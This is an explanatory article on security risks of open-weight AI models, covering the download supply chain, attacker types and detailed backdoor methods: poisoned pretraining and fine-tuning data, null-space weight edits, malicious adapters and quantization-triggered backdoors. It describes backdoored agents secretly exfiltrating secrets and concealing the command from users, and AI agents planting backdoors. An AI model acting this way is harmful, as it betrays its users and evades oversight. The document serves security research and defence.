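# Security risks of open-weight AI models: hidden backdoors, biased fine-tuning and flaws nobody can patch centrally

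## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs for a given input. Training adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the model predicts its training text well. A model can have billions of weights, and the largest published models have trillions. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek models are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are hosted models, which users can reach only through a provider's servers, so the provider can change them for everyone at once.

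A company with its own copy of a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, keep its data there, adapt the model to its language or trade, and go on using it if the developer closes down. But anyone else can also alter the weights and republish them, and no one can recall the copies already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy is responsible for checking it for tampering and installing fixes. Some people remove a model's safeguards to misuse it, which is a separate problem from the risks to people who run a model in good faith.

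### What a download contains

Most people get open-weight models from a model hub, a website where developers upload and describe models for others to download. The main one is Hugging Face. Each model there has its own repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder that can contain any files. For a language model the folder usually holds:

- the weight files, which make up nearly all of the download;
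- a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers so that other software can assemble it;
- a tokenizer, the rules that cut text into short pieces and give each piece a number;
- a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads;
- sometimes program code, which the user's computer has to run before an unusual model will load.

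Nobody can read the weights for meaning. The other files published with them are short enough to inspect, but they also affect what the model does. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that the chat template runs every time someone sends the model a message. The template shapes the input before the model processes the user's words. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a changed tokenizer can split dangerous strings differently. An adapter (a small add-on file of extra weights) can change the model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Some file formats pack the weights, tokenizer settings and template into one file, so a user who thinks they are downloading only the weights gets the other two as well.

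### From developer to application

Few users run exactly what the original developer released. For example, BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?*). The later steps below illustrate what typically happens to such models, not the history of one particular file.

When Google was training Gemma 2, its staff could influence the weights, and so could outsiders whose writing ended up in the training data. Google's reviewers and testers had the best chance of noticing anything wrong, while everyone else saw only the finished weights.

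On the hub, whoever holds the account that owns a repository can replace its files at any time. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that Hugging Face therefore recommends pinning a revision, or fixing on one recorded version, for models that need their own code to load. A stranger can also post an altered copy on another site under the same name. Users can detect the change by comparing the copy's hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, with those of the original. Zingg and colleagues point out that not every user knows to do this or does it habitually. The hub also scans uploaded files and code for malware, but these scans don't check what the weights have learned.

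The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A fine-tuner can change any weight. Comparing the model's hash with the original's is then no longer useful, because an honest fine-tune differs from its parent just as a poisoned one does. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used metadata and descriptions to map the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Two models with the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Differences from the parent are therefore normal and give a user no reason for suspicion. The original developer takes no part in the fine-tuning and may never hear of it.

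Someone, often a third party, then quantizes the model so that it fits on ordinary hardware. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid of values so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models. If such an uploader changed something besides the precision, users would probably struggle to tell, because they already expect a compressed model to answer a little differently.

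A runtime is the software, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM, that loads the weights and runs the model. Its maintainers can set a default or introduce a bug that changes how every model behaves on it. The runtime is the most visible part of the chain because it is ordinary source code that other programmers can read, test and correct.

Last, a programmer builds an application around the model, such as a customer-service assistant, and gives the model instructions and access to tools. Many programmers start from someone else's example. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes developers who use trusted weights on standard serving software but copy the wrapper and configuration files from a demonstration project. People who use the finished assistant may not know which model it runs on or who quantized it.

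Fine-tuned, merged, compressed and converted versions of a model are all derivatives. A user of a derivative would want provenance, meaning evidence of who made it, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since. Conventional software has standards that cryptographically tie a finished program to the process that built it, but *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* finds no equivalent guarantee for the chat templates distributed with open-weight models. Some companies add their own checks. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, requires a security scan and a safer file format, and restricts custom code, before a customer can import a model from Hugging Face. These checks protect Azure's customers from bad files much better than from bad weights.

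### The same model behind one provider's servers

One organisation controls almost every stage of a hosted model's deployment. The provider holds the weights, filters inputs and outputs, keeps logs it can search for attacks, and decides when to update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates how publishing the weights changes this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

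In software security terms, OpenAI could issue a patch, a change that removes a known flaw from a model or from software, and was a central update authority, a party able to deliver a fix to every running copy. An open-weight model has no such authority. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can replace their own copies overnight but cannot change anyone else's.

Running a downloaded model also has advantages over using a hosted one. Users of a hosted model have to trust the provider to serve the model it advertises and not to change it without telling them, and they can test it only by sending questions and reading the answers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy knows that it is the same model they tested last month, but the copy also doesn't receive fixes unless the user installs them.

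### Who might attack, and whom publication helps

Zingg and colleagues sort the possible attackers into four groups by what each can access. Their paper reviews other researchers' results, and they tie its conclusions to the tools available in 2026.

An inference-time adversary can change only the model's input. Such attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a model into harmful answers, and indirect prompt injections, which threaten users acting in good faith. For example, a shop might hide instructions on a product page so that customers' shopping agents buy a more expensive item. Published weights help this attacker considerably, because the attacker can calculate which inputs will work instead of guessing from replies, and can practise offline where no provider is watching. Attacks developed this way sometimes work against other models too, including hosted ones. The advantage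 is limited, since attackers without access to the weights already succeed often.

The external model poisoner is also an outsider, but tries to change the model itself. One method is to post doctored text on websites that developers collect for training, which works against both hosted and open-weight models. This is easier if the developer has published its rules for filtering that text, because the attacker can write text that passes them. The other method is to download a model, alter it and pass it off as the original, which is possible only when the weights are published.

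Publishing a model's weights does little to help a malicious insider, such as an engineer who slips in training examples that make the model more likely to write insecure code, because the insider already has access. If anything, publishing the training code makes the insider slightly more likely to be caught, since outsiders can check how the code selects and orders data for signs of manipulation.

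The remaining adversary is a malicious developer, an organisation that deliberately releases a model that works against its users, such as an agent that covertly sends their data home. Publishing the weights limits this developer somewhat. It cannot later replace the model for people who run their own copies, and anyone can inspect the model for whatever it has hidden. Supporters of openness argue that this exposure is a deterrent. Zingg and colleagues doubt that it deters much while detection is unlikely, and detection is unlikely because inspecting weights reveals so little about behaviour. That seems right as an argument about incentives, but it is not based on measurement.

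### Open weights, open data and open pipelines

How far the public can check an open-weight model, as it can check open-source software, depends partly on what the developer has published. Open data means all or a large part of the text and examples used at every stage of training. An open pipeline means the code and documentation for preparing that data, training the model and evaluating it. Zingg and colleagues call a model fully transparent only when its weights, data and pipeline are all public, and they classify current models as follows.

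| What the developer publishes | Examples |
|---|---|
| None of the three | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Weights only | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3, BgGPT |
| Weights and data | Zamba2, Jupiter-N-120B |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

Most widely used models fall in the "weights only" row. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

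Publishing the training data along with the weights gives outsiders only limited assurance about a model. Developers often generate part of that data with another model whose own training is secret, and a model can inherit traits from the one that generated its training data. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the published data produced the published weights, because retraining is expensive and does not reproduce the weights exactly.

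### How many people this affects

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), using the hub's own autumn figures. The hub had gained about 2 million repositories in ten months, though that count seems to include datasets and demo apps as well as models. Software agents created roughly one in seven new repositories in September. Huang (2026), announcing the chipmaker's agreement to buy the hub in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it.

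Most of those models pose little security risk, even if someone tampers with them, because so few people download them. According to the hub's summer report, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A tampered version of a popular model, or a convincing imitation of one, could reach far more people, and developers adapt popular models into many others. The same report found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

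Alibaba's Qwen is the extreme case. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months. In August, Alibaba counted over 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face's report that month counted 151,448 on its own site. The Hugging Face count had passed 170,000 by the autumn. Part of the gap may be derivatives hosted elsewhere. There is no agreed list of derivatives, which would make it hard to warn all their users of a flaw in the parent model.

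Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a file many times and never run it, but survey and traffic data also suggest that open models are widely used. In a developer survey published in September 2026 by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August were open-weight.

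### Three risks

This arrangement leads to three claims about the danger to ordinary users, and each needs evidence. The first is that a downloaded model may contain hidden functionality, meaning anything the model or its files can do that nobody told the user about. This includes concealed code and backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. A trigger may be a word, a topic or a date. The second claim is that biased fine-tuning, which uses slanted or selected data, can make a model's answers systematically favour a view, party or product without its users noticing. The third is that flaws persist in open-weight models after they are found, either because no reliable patch exists or because nobody can deliver one to the copies in use. For the first two claims, the evidence has to show how easily an attacker can produce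 the problem in an experiment and whether anyone has found it in models that people actually download. For the third, it has to show how long vulnerable copies stay in use once a fix is available.

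## How a backdoor is put into a model's weights

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put a backdoor in a classifier for American street signs by training it to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it. On signs without the sticker, it did about as well as a classifier without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. The paper describes the risk to people who pay someone else to train a network or who download a trained one, and nearly everyone who runs an open-weight model is now in the second group.

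A language model can have the same kind of backdoor, triggered by text instead of the sticker. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that such a backdoor could stay dormant inside a product until the name of one particular customer appears.

### The attacker's objective

An attacker has two goals, which Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, call effectiveness and stealthiness. With the trigger, the model has to do what the attacker wants. Without it, the model has to behave like the clean one. Both goals fit into a single loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

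$$L(\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p_{\theta'}(y^{*} \mid x \oplus t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the clean weights and $\theta'$ for the altered ones, $x$ is an ordinary input, $x \oplus t$ is that input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x}$ means an average over ordinary inputs.

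A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two models' probabilities on ordinary inputs. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term applies only to inputs with the trigger. It is about 14 if the altered model gives the target output a probability of one in a million, and it falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how much damage to ordinary behaviour the attacker will accept for a more reliable backdoor.

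Few attackers compute this general form exactly. When an attacker poisons training data, the clean examples take the place of the first term and the poisoned examples the second, so the attacker never has to change the loss function. An attacker who edits weights can handle the terms one at a time.

The two goals conflict little because a model has billions of weights and the trigger appears in almost no ordinary text. Many different settings of the weights therefore produce the same outputs on everyday inputs but different outputs on the trigger. Standard benchmarks test only everyday inputs, so a backdoored model can match the clean one on a benchmark of any length, provided that none of the questions contains the trigger.

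### Poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can poison this stage by planting malicious text on web pages, without access to the developer.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. As is usual, the larger models trained on more text, and the largest trained on more than twenty times as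 much as the smallest.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred documents did not reliably create a backdoor in models of any size, but 250 did at every size, so the 13-billion-weight model needed no more than the 600-million-weight one. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's. If the pattern holds, bigger training sets make the attacker's job easier, because they draw on more of the web while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same.

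Gibberish is a very mild harm, though. The team chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not put the models through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, so they could not tell whether the backdoor would survive it. In a smaller experiment, they trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. This behaviour slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

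Anthropic adds, in its account of the study, that the hard part for attackers is getting chosen text into a particular company's training set at all, and that the number of documents has rarely held them back. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, for example. Getting text included may still be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set.

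A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a backdoor that triggers harmful actions could survive clean post-training. Zhang trained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that works at a computer's command line. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. That is roughly 600 times the share of poison that produced gibberish in the 13-billion-weight model, which suggests that harmful actions take more poison than garbled answers, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison. The attack still worked occasionally with only 0.0005% of the text poisoned.

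These are small models, but clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors survived safety training, though they inserted them after pretraining.

When a backdoor comes from poisoned pretraining data, it is already in the developer's official release, so the file's hash will match and any signature will be valid. The evidence is in the training text, which few developers publish.

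### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and people often assemble them from public collections, paid contractors' work and the outputs of other models. An attacker can contribute to any of these sources. An attacker can also download a model, fine-tune it on poisoned data and publish the result.

Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment at the fine-tuning stage, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

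Clean data can even create a backdoor that the poison alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't contain it, if another copy of the same model produced the data. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.

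The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or with none. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered 72% of unrelated test questions in German when the user gave the trigger name, and none otherwise. But fine-tuning on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the team held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero when every list was poisoned.

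Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model in which the trait depends on two quantities, $a$ for the task of continuing a number list and $b$ for the trigger name. Every poisoned example includes both the task and the name, so the data determines only the sum $a + b$. Training then tends to attribute the trait to the task, which has no effect when someone asks an ordinary question. Clean examples include the same task without the trait, which pushes $a$ towards zero, so $b$ must grow to keep the sum the same.

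The effect also occurs without number lists or data from another copy of the model. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which users with the trigger name asked for a bird and received a name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to those users. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names raised the figure to 71.9%.

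A more worrying version used examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria. The trigger was an instruction asking for that behaviour. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but did not change the rate under a normal instruction. The effect is strong only if the clean data resembles the poisoned data in task and format, and it requires a minimum amount of poisoned data.

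One way to vet a dataset from a stranger is to fine-tune a model on it and test the result. The 5,000 number lists would have passed, because the backdoor appears only when a well-meaning fine-tuner combines them with clean data for the same task, which is an ordinary thing to do.

A poisoned fine-tune may not be detectable from how much of the model it changed. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared one poisoned and one clean fine-tune of the same Llama model. Each had changed 196 tensors, the blocks in which a file stores weights.

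### Editing a few weights directly

An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing the model's weights, without retraining it on poisoned data. This requires write access to the weight file, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has for their own copy.

Yin and colleagues show how an editor can deal with the two terms of the loss separately. Inside each layer of a language model, a matrix $W$ multiplies a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The attacker wants to add an edit $\Delta$ to this matrix. First the attacker runs many clean prompts through the model and records the lists of numbers that reach $W$, as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. The edit then has to satisfy

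$$\Delta K_0 = 0, \quad\text{so that}\quad (W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The layer therefore gives exactly the same output as before on all the recorded prompts. The edit acts only in the null space of the clean inputs, meaning the directions those inputs do not use. Among such edits, the attacker chooses the one that best produces the desired behaviour on triggered inputs.

The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which matters to a company that relies on the model to refuse them. Earlier editing methods made the reply open with a word such as "Sure", but the model would then refuse a few words later because the rest of its safety training was intact. Yin and colleagues instead pushed the model's internal state in the direction that leads from refusal to compliance.

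On one set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2-7b-chat complied with 60% when the trigger was present and 1% when it was absent. The original model complied with almost none. The backdoor was less well hidden on a different set, where compliance without the trigger rose from 6.1% to 9.7%. The equation's guarantee does not cover prompts unlike the recorded ones, and in practice the method also treats very small values as zero.

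Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tested how few weights such an edit has to change, using 18 models from 14 architecture families that ranged from 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. At each step, the method calculated which weights would most raise the probability of a short marker word after the trigger, then adjusted those slightly. On Microsoft's Phi-2, it succeeded in 332 seconds and changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 weights, or about one in 456,000. On eight fixed test prompts, the original and altered models had the same most likely next token at every position, and the average divergence between them was 0.000015.

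That result is impressive, but it covers only one model, one harmless word and eight prompts, a tiny sample of what people ask. Results on the other models were much more mixed. The exact marker appeared in 8 of the 18 models in the main set of runs, and in two more when Tanveer allowed larger changes. Of the six models that Tanveer tested for drift from the original, only Phi-2 stayed within the chosen limit. Phi-4-mini produced the marker, but its perplexity on the test prompts, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, which its users would surely notice.

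A longer target was also harder. Tanveer tried to make Phi-2 write a formatted request to run a tool, but 10,000 steps were not enough. The same approach worked on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

A small edit can still be conspicuous. Compared with the original weights, the most heavily altered part of Phi-2 stood out by more than 200 standard deviations. Tanveer's scanner makes this comparison, which requires a trusted copy of the original.

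Weight editing used to require some expertise, but AI agents can now do much of the work. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in plain language what a backdoor should do. The agents then worked out which weights to change in five open models that process images and text. Some edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights. Each backdoor cost under $30, and the best ones worked every time.

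### Malicious adapters and merges

An attacker can distribute a backdoor without the model by putting it in an adapter, a small file of weights that is loaded alongside the model. LoRA, a widely used type of adapter, leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. The attacker trains $B$ and $A$ on poisoned examples and uploads them, and any user who loads the file adds the backdoor to their model.

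Adapters can be very small. At a November 2026 conference held by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, researchers presented a backdoor for Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model that security teams use to analyse threats. The backdoor consisted of 136 kilobytes of new weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. The researchers reported their work to Cisco.

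The trigger can be the platform the model runs on, rather than anything in the conversation. The same model produces slightly different numbers on different chips because the chips round and add differently. In *FloatDoor*, Eisenbarth (2026) used one adapter to magnify those differences and a second to link one platform's numerical pattern to malicious behaviour. The altered Qwen3-4B wrote code with exploitable flaws on the chosen platform and behaved normally on others. A company that checked this model on its office machines and then ran it on a rented server could miss the backdoor even if it had tested every possible prompt.

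While an adapter remains a separate file, a user can compare the model's behaviour with and without it, and can delete it, which is an advantage over the other routes. But people often merge an adapter into the model by permanently adding $BA$ to $W$, then publish the result as a single model with no separate malicious part to remove. They also merge whole models. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues (2024) on how backdoored adapters spread through merging and re-uploading.

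### How a planted output does damage

Whatever the route, a backdoored model still only produces text. The damage depends on who or what acts on that text.

A coding assistant's output usually goes to a programmer. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains how the maker of BadSeek, an open coding model from early 2025, trained it over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote. A programmer who reads the suggested code carefully may catch the flaw, but if they accept it, the flaw reaches everybody who uses the finished program, even though the model never had access to those users' computers.

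An agent often acts on the text a model writes before anyone reads it. It consists of the model and a harness, a program that connects the model to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness interprets it, checks whether the model has permission, and carries it out. Tanveer rightly treats these as separate steps, because an attacker who gets a model to write a well-formed request has not necessarily taken over a computer.

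Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tested a backdoor attack from start to finish. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B in about three hours on a single Apple computer. The trigger was having a command-line tool available on the first turn of a conversation, so the attack did not depend on what the user typed. Once triggered, the model requested one command, which read a secret from the machine's settings and sent it out inside domain-name lookups, the routine queries that computers use to find websites. The model then answered the user's question without mentioning the command.

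The two researchers tested the model in 45 combinations of tool format and computer setup, and it behaved as they had designed it to in all 45. In a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs) that blocked all traffic except name lookups, the model leaked the secret in five of six tool formats. Instructions forbidding the model to run commands failed in all 20 trials. The altered model got all twelve ordinary tasks right, while the original got eleven. Someone who downloaded the altered model and tried it out as a chatbot would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

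The experiment was limited to one model, one harness and a fake secret. The model also always issued the same command, so a known version of the attack would be easy to recognise.

Other security companies have built or announced similar backdoors. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 making a version of Qwen2.5-7B that has a coding agent download and run a script when a trigger phrase appears. Haryati and Zychlinski report that the script collects the project's passwords and keys, and that the backdoor worked in every triggered test and never went off by accident. In October 2026, Pillar Security announced a backdoor called BadEngram in open-weight language models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026).

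In Haryati and Zychlinski's tests, a model with the same weights either leaked a secret or did no harm, depending on its tool permissions. Without a command-line tool, the model did nothing unusual. With the tool but no secret in the settings, the command ran but sent nothing. When the network answered lookups only for approved addresses, the model tried to send the secret but failed.

Another option is to inspect each request before the harness carries it out. Pallakonda and colleagues (2026), cited by Haryati and Zychlinski, tested this on a backdoor they had built to steal credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Their monitor caught every instance they tried and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless cases.

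None of these controls requires the user to know whether the model has a backdoor, so they are more dependable than instructing the model not to misbehave. However, an agent that cannot use a command line or reach the network is much less useful.

### Whether publishing the weights makes insertion easier

Publication makes some of these routes much easier and leaves others as they were.

| Route | Who can use it against a hosted model | Who can use it against an open-weight model |
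|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | The same people |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | People who supply data to the provider, or to a customer who fine-tunes through its service | The same kinds of people, and anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy |
| Direct editing of weights | An insider or an intruder | Anyone, on a copy of their own |
| Adapter or merge | An insider or an intruder | Anyone whose file a user chooses to load |

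Souly and colleagues even planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published, by sending poisoned examples through the company's public fine-tuning service. The backdoors affected only the researchers' own fine-tuned versions, not the model other customers used. Poisoned pretraining data would affect every user, and a hosted model is no better protected than an open-weight one against the insertion itself.

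Publishing the weights of a capable model lets other people modify it cheaply. Someone who wanted to distribute a backdoored assistant would otherwise have to train a competent one first, which few people can afford. Starting from published weights, researchers have made backdoored models for tens of dollars or in a few hours on one computer.

Publishing a model's weights also gives an attacker a way to distribute an altered copy, because people are used to downloading models that strangers have changed. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. If someone also added a backdoor to one of these models, it would not stand out.

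The attacker still has to get people to use the altered model, and most uploads to Hugging Face attract almost no users. The plausible attackers Tanveer lists therefore already have an audience or can reach someone else's: a dishonest maintainer, an intruder in a publisher's account, or someone who can swap the file between a download site and the user. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* shows that a poisoned chat template can also plant a backdoor, so an attacker in any of those positions may not need to change the weights.

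## Backdoors that switch on when a user compresses or fine-tunes the model

A user can trigger a backdoor by modifying the model, without any special word or topic in the conversation. An attacker can publish a model that behaves well as downloaded but misbehaves once a user quantizes it, fine-tunes it or prunes it (deletes the less important weights to save memory). The attacker doesn't need to do anything after uploading the model. Someone who tests only the published file can miss the problem, because the misbehavior appears only after the modification.

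### How rounding can hide a malicious model

Quantization rounds many different weights to the same stored value. If the steps are 0.1 apart, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Suppose a malicious model has a weight of 0.34. The attacker can change it to 0.26 before publishing the model, and the user's computer will still round it to 0.3. A model has billions of weights that can each be adjusted slightly in this way, so the attacker may be able to make the published model behave well without changing the quantized one.

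Researchers first built such backdoors in image classifiers, as in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended them to language models. They targeted LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, three simple quantization methods that people often run on their own machines. Each method splits the weights into blocks, divides every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, $s$, and rounds the result to the nearest value in a fixed list $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 < \dots$. A weight $w$ that rounds to $\alpha_j$ will keep doing so as long as

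$$s\cdot\frac{\alpha_{j-1}+\alpha_j}{2} \;<\; w \;<\; s\cdot\frac{\alpha_j+\alpha_{j+1}}{2}.$$

If $s = 1$ and the neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the range is 0.25 to 0.35. At either end of the list, the range stops at the last value. The attacker does not change the largest weight in each block, because that would change $s$ and so the whole grid.

The attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave, then calculates the range within which each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and finally fine-tunes the model again on good examples to remove the bad behaviour. Whenever this last round of training pushes a weight out of its range, the attacker's program moves it back in, a technique called projected gradient descent. The repaired model therefore rounds to exactly the same malicious model as before. To cover several quantization methods at once, the attacker keeps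 each weight where the methods' ranges overlap. A well-behaved model is not guaranteed to exist within these limits, but the team found one in each of its three attack scenarios.

One scenario was insecure code. On prompts that tested for four Python vulnerabilities, 70.5% of the original StarCoder-3b's answers were secure. The altered model scored 82.6% before quantization, so it looked like an improvement, but it scored 2.8% after LLM.int8() quantization. In another scenario, the team trained Gemma-2b to mention McDonald's, which it did in 0.13% of its answers before quantization and in up to 74.7% after. The team also trained it to refuse harmless requests, which it did at rates of 0.73% before quantization and up to 39.1% after. General benchmark scores mostly stayed close to the original models', so a leaderboard would not have exposed the attack.

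These were small models, and the three methods were not the ones most people use. Many local users run models in the GGUF format, which llama.cpp and Ollama read. GGUF's popular "k-quant" methods optimize the scale of each block using all the weights in it, so an attacker cannot calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its stored value. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) approximates this range by letting each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one. For a weight of 0.34, the range would be 0.3 to 0.34. Moving a weight towards its rounded value shrinks the rounding error, and most weights then keep the same stored value.

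Approximate ranges were enough for the attack to work. One altered Llama-3.1-8B wrote secure code every time at full precision, compared with 71.5% of the time for the original. In nine k-quant formats, the altered model did so only 11.3% to 44.4% of the time. A second version mentioned McDonald's in 0.9% of its answers at full precision and in 23.9% to 85.9% after quantization. A third refused 1.6% of harmless requests at full precision and 21.1% to 31.7% after quantization. The abstract gives only the largest gap for each behaviour, but even the smallest gaps would matter to a user.

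K-quant conversion takes more computing than simpler methods, so users often leave it to third parties. A third party could convert the attacker's model and unknowingly publish the malicious version under their own trusted name.

### Newer quantization attacks

Other popular formats resisted these attacks until *Widening the Gap* (2026) described one that works on AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's "I-quants". The attack plants a few very large weights, which stretch the grid. For example, a grid with seven steps on each side of zero has steps of 0.1 if the largest weight in the block is 0.7. If the attacker adds a weight of 7, the steps grow to 1, and 0.26 and 0.34 both round to zero instead of 0.3. By choosing which blocks get an outlier, the attacker controls where in the model quantization wipes out the other weights.

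Attacks on the simpler formats have become stronger too. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several attacks on the same models. The 2024 method made a quantized Gemma-2-2B refuse about 11% of harmless requests, while the method from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) made it refuse all of them.

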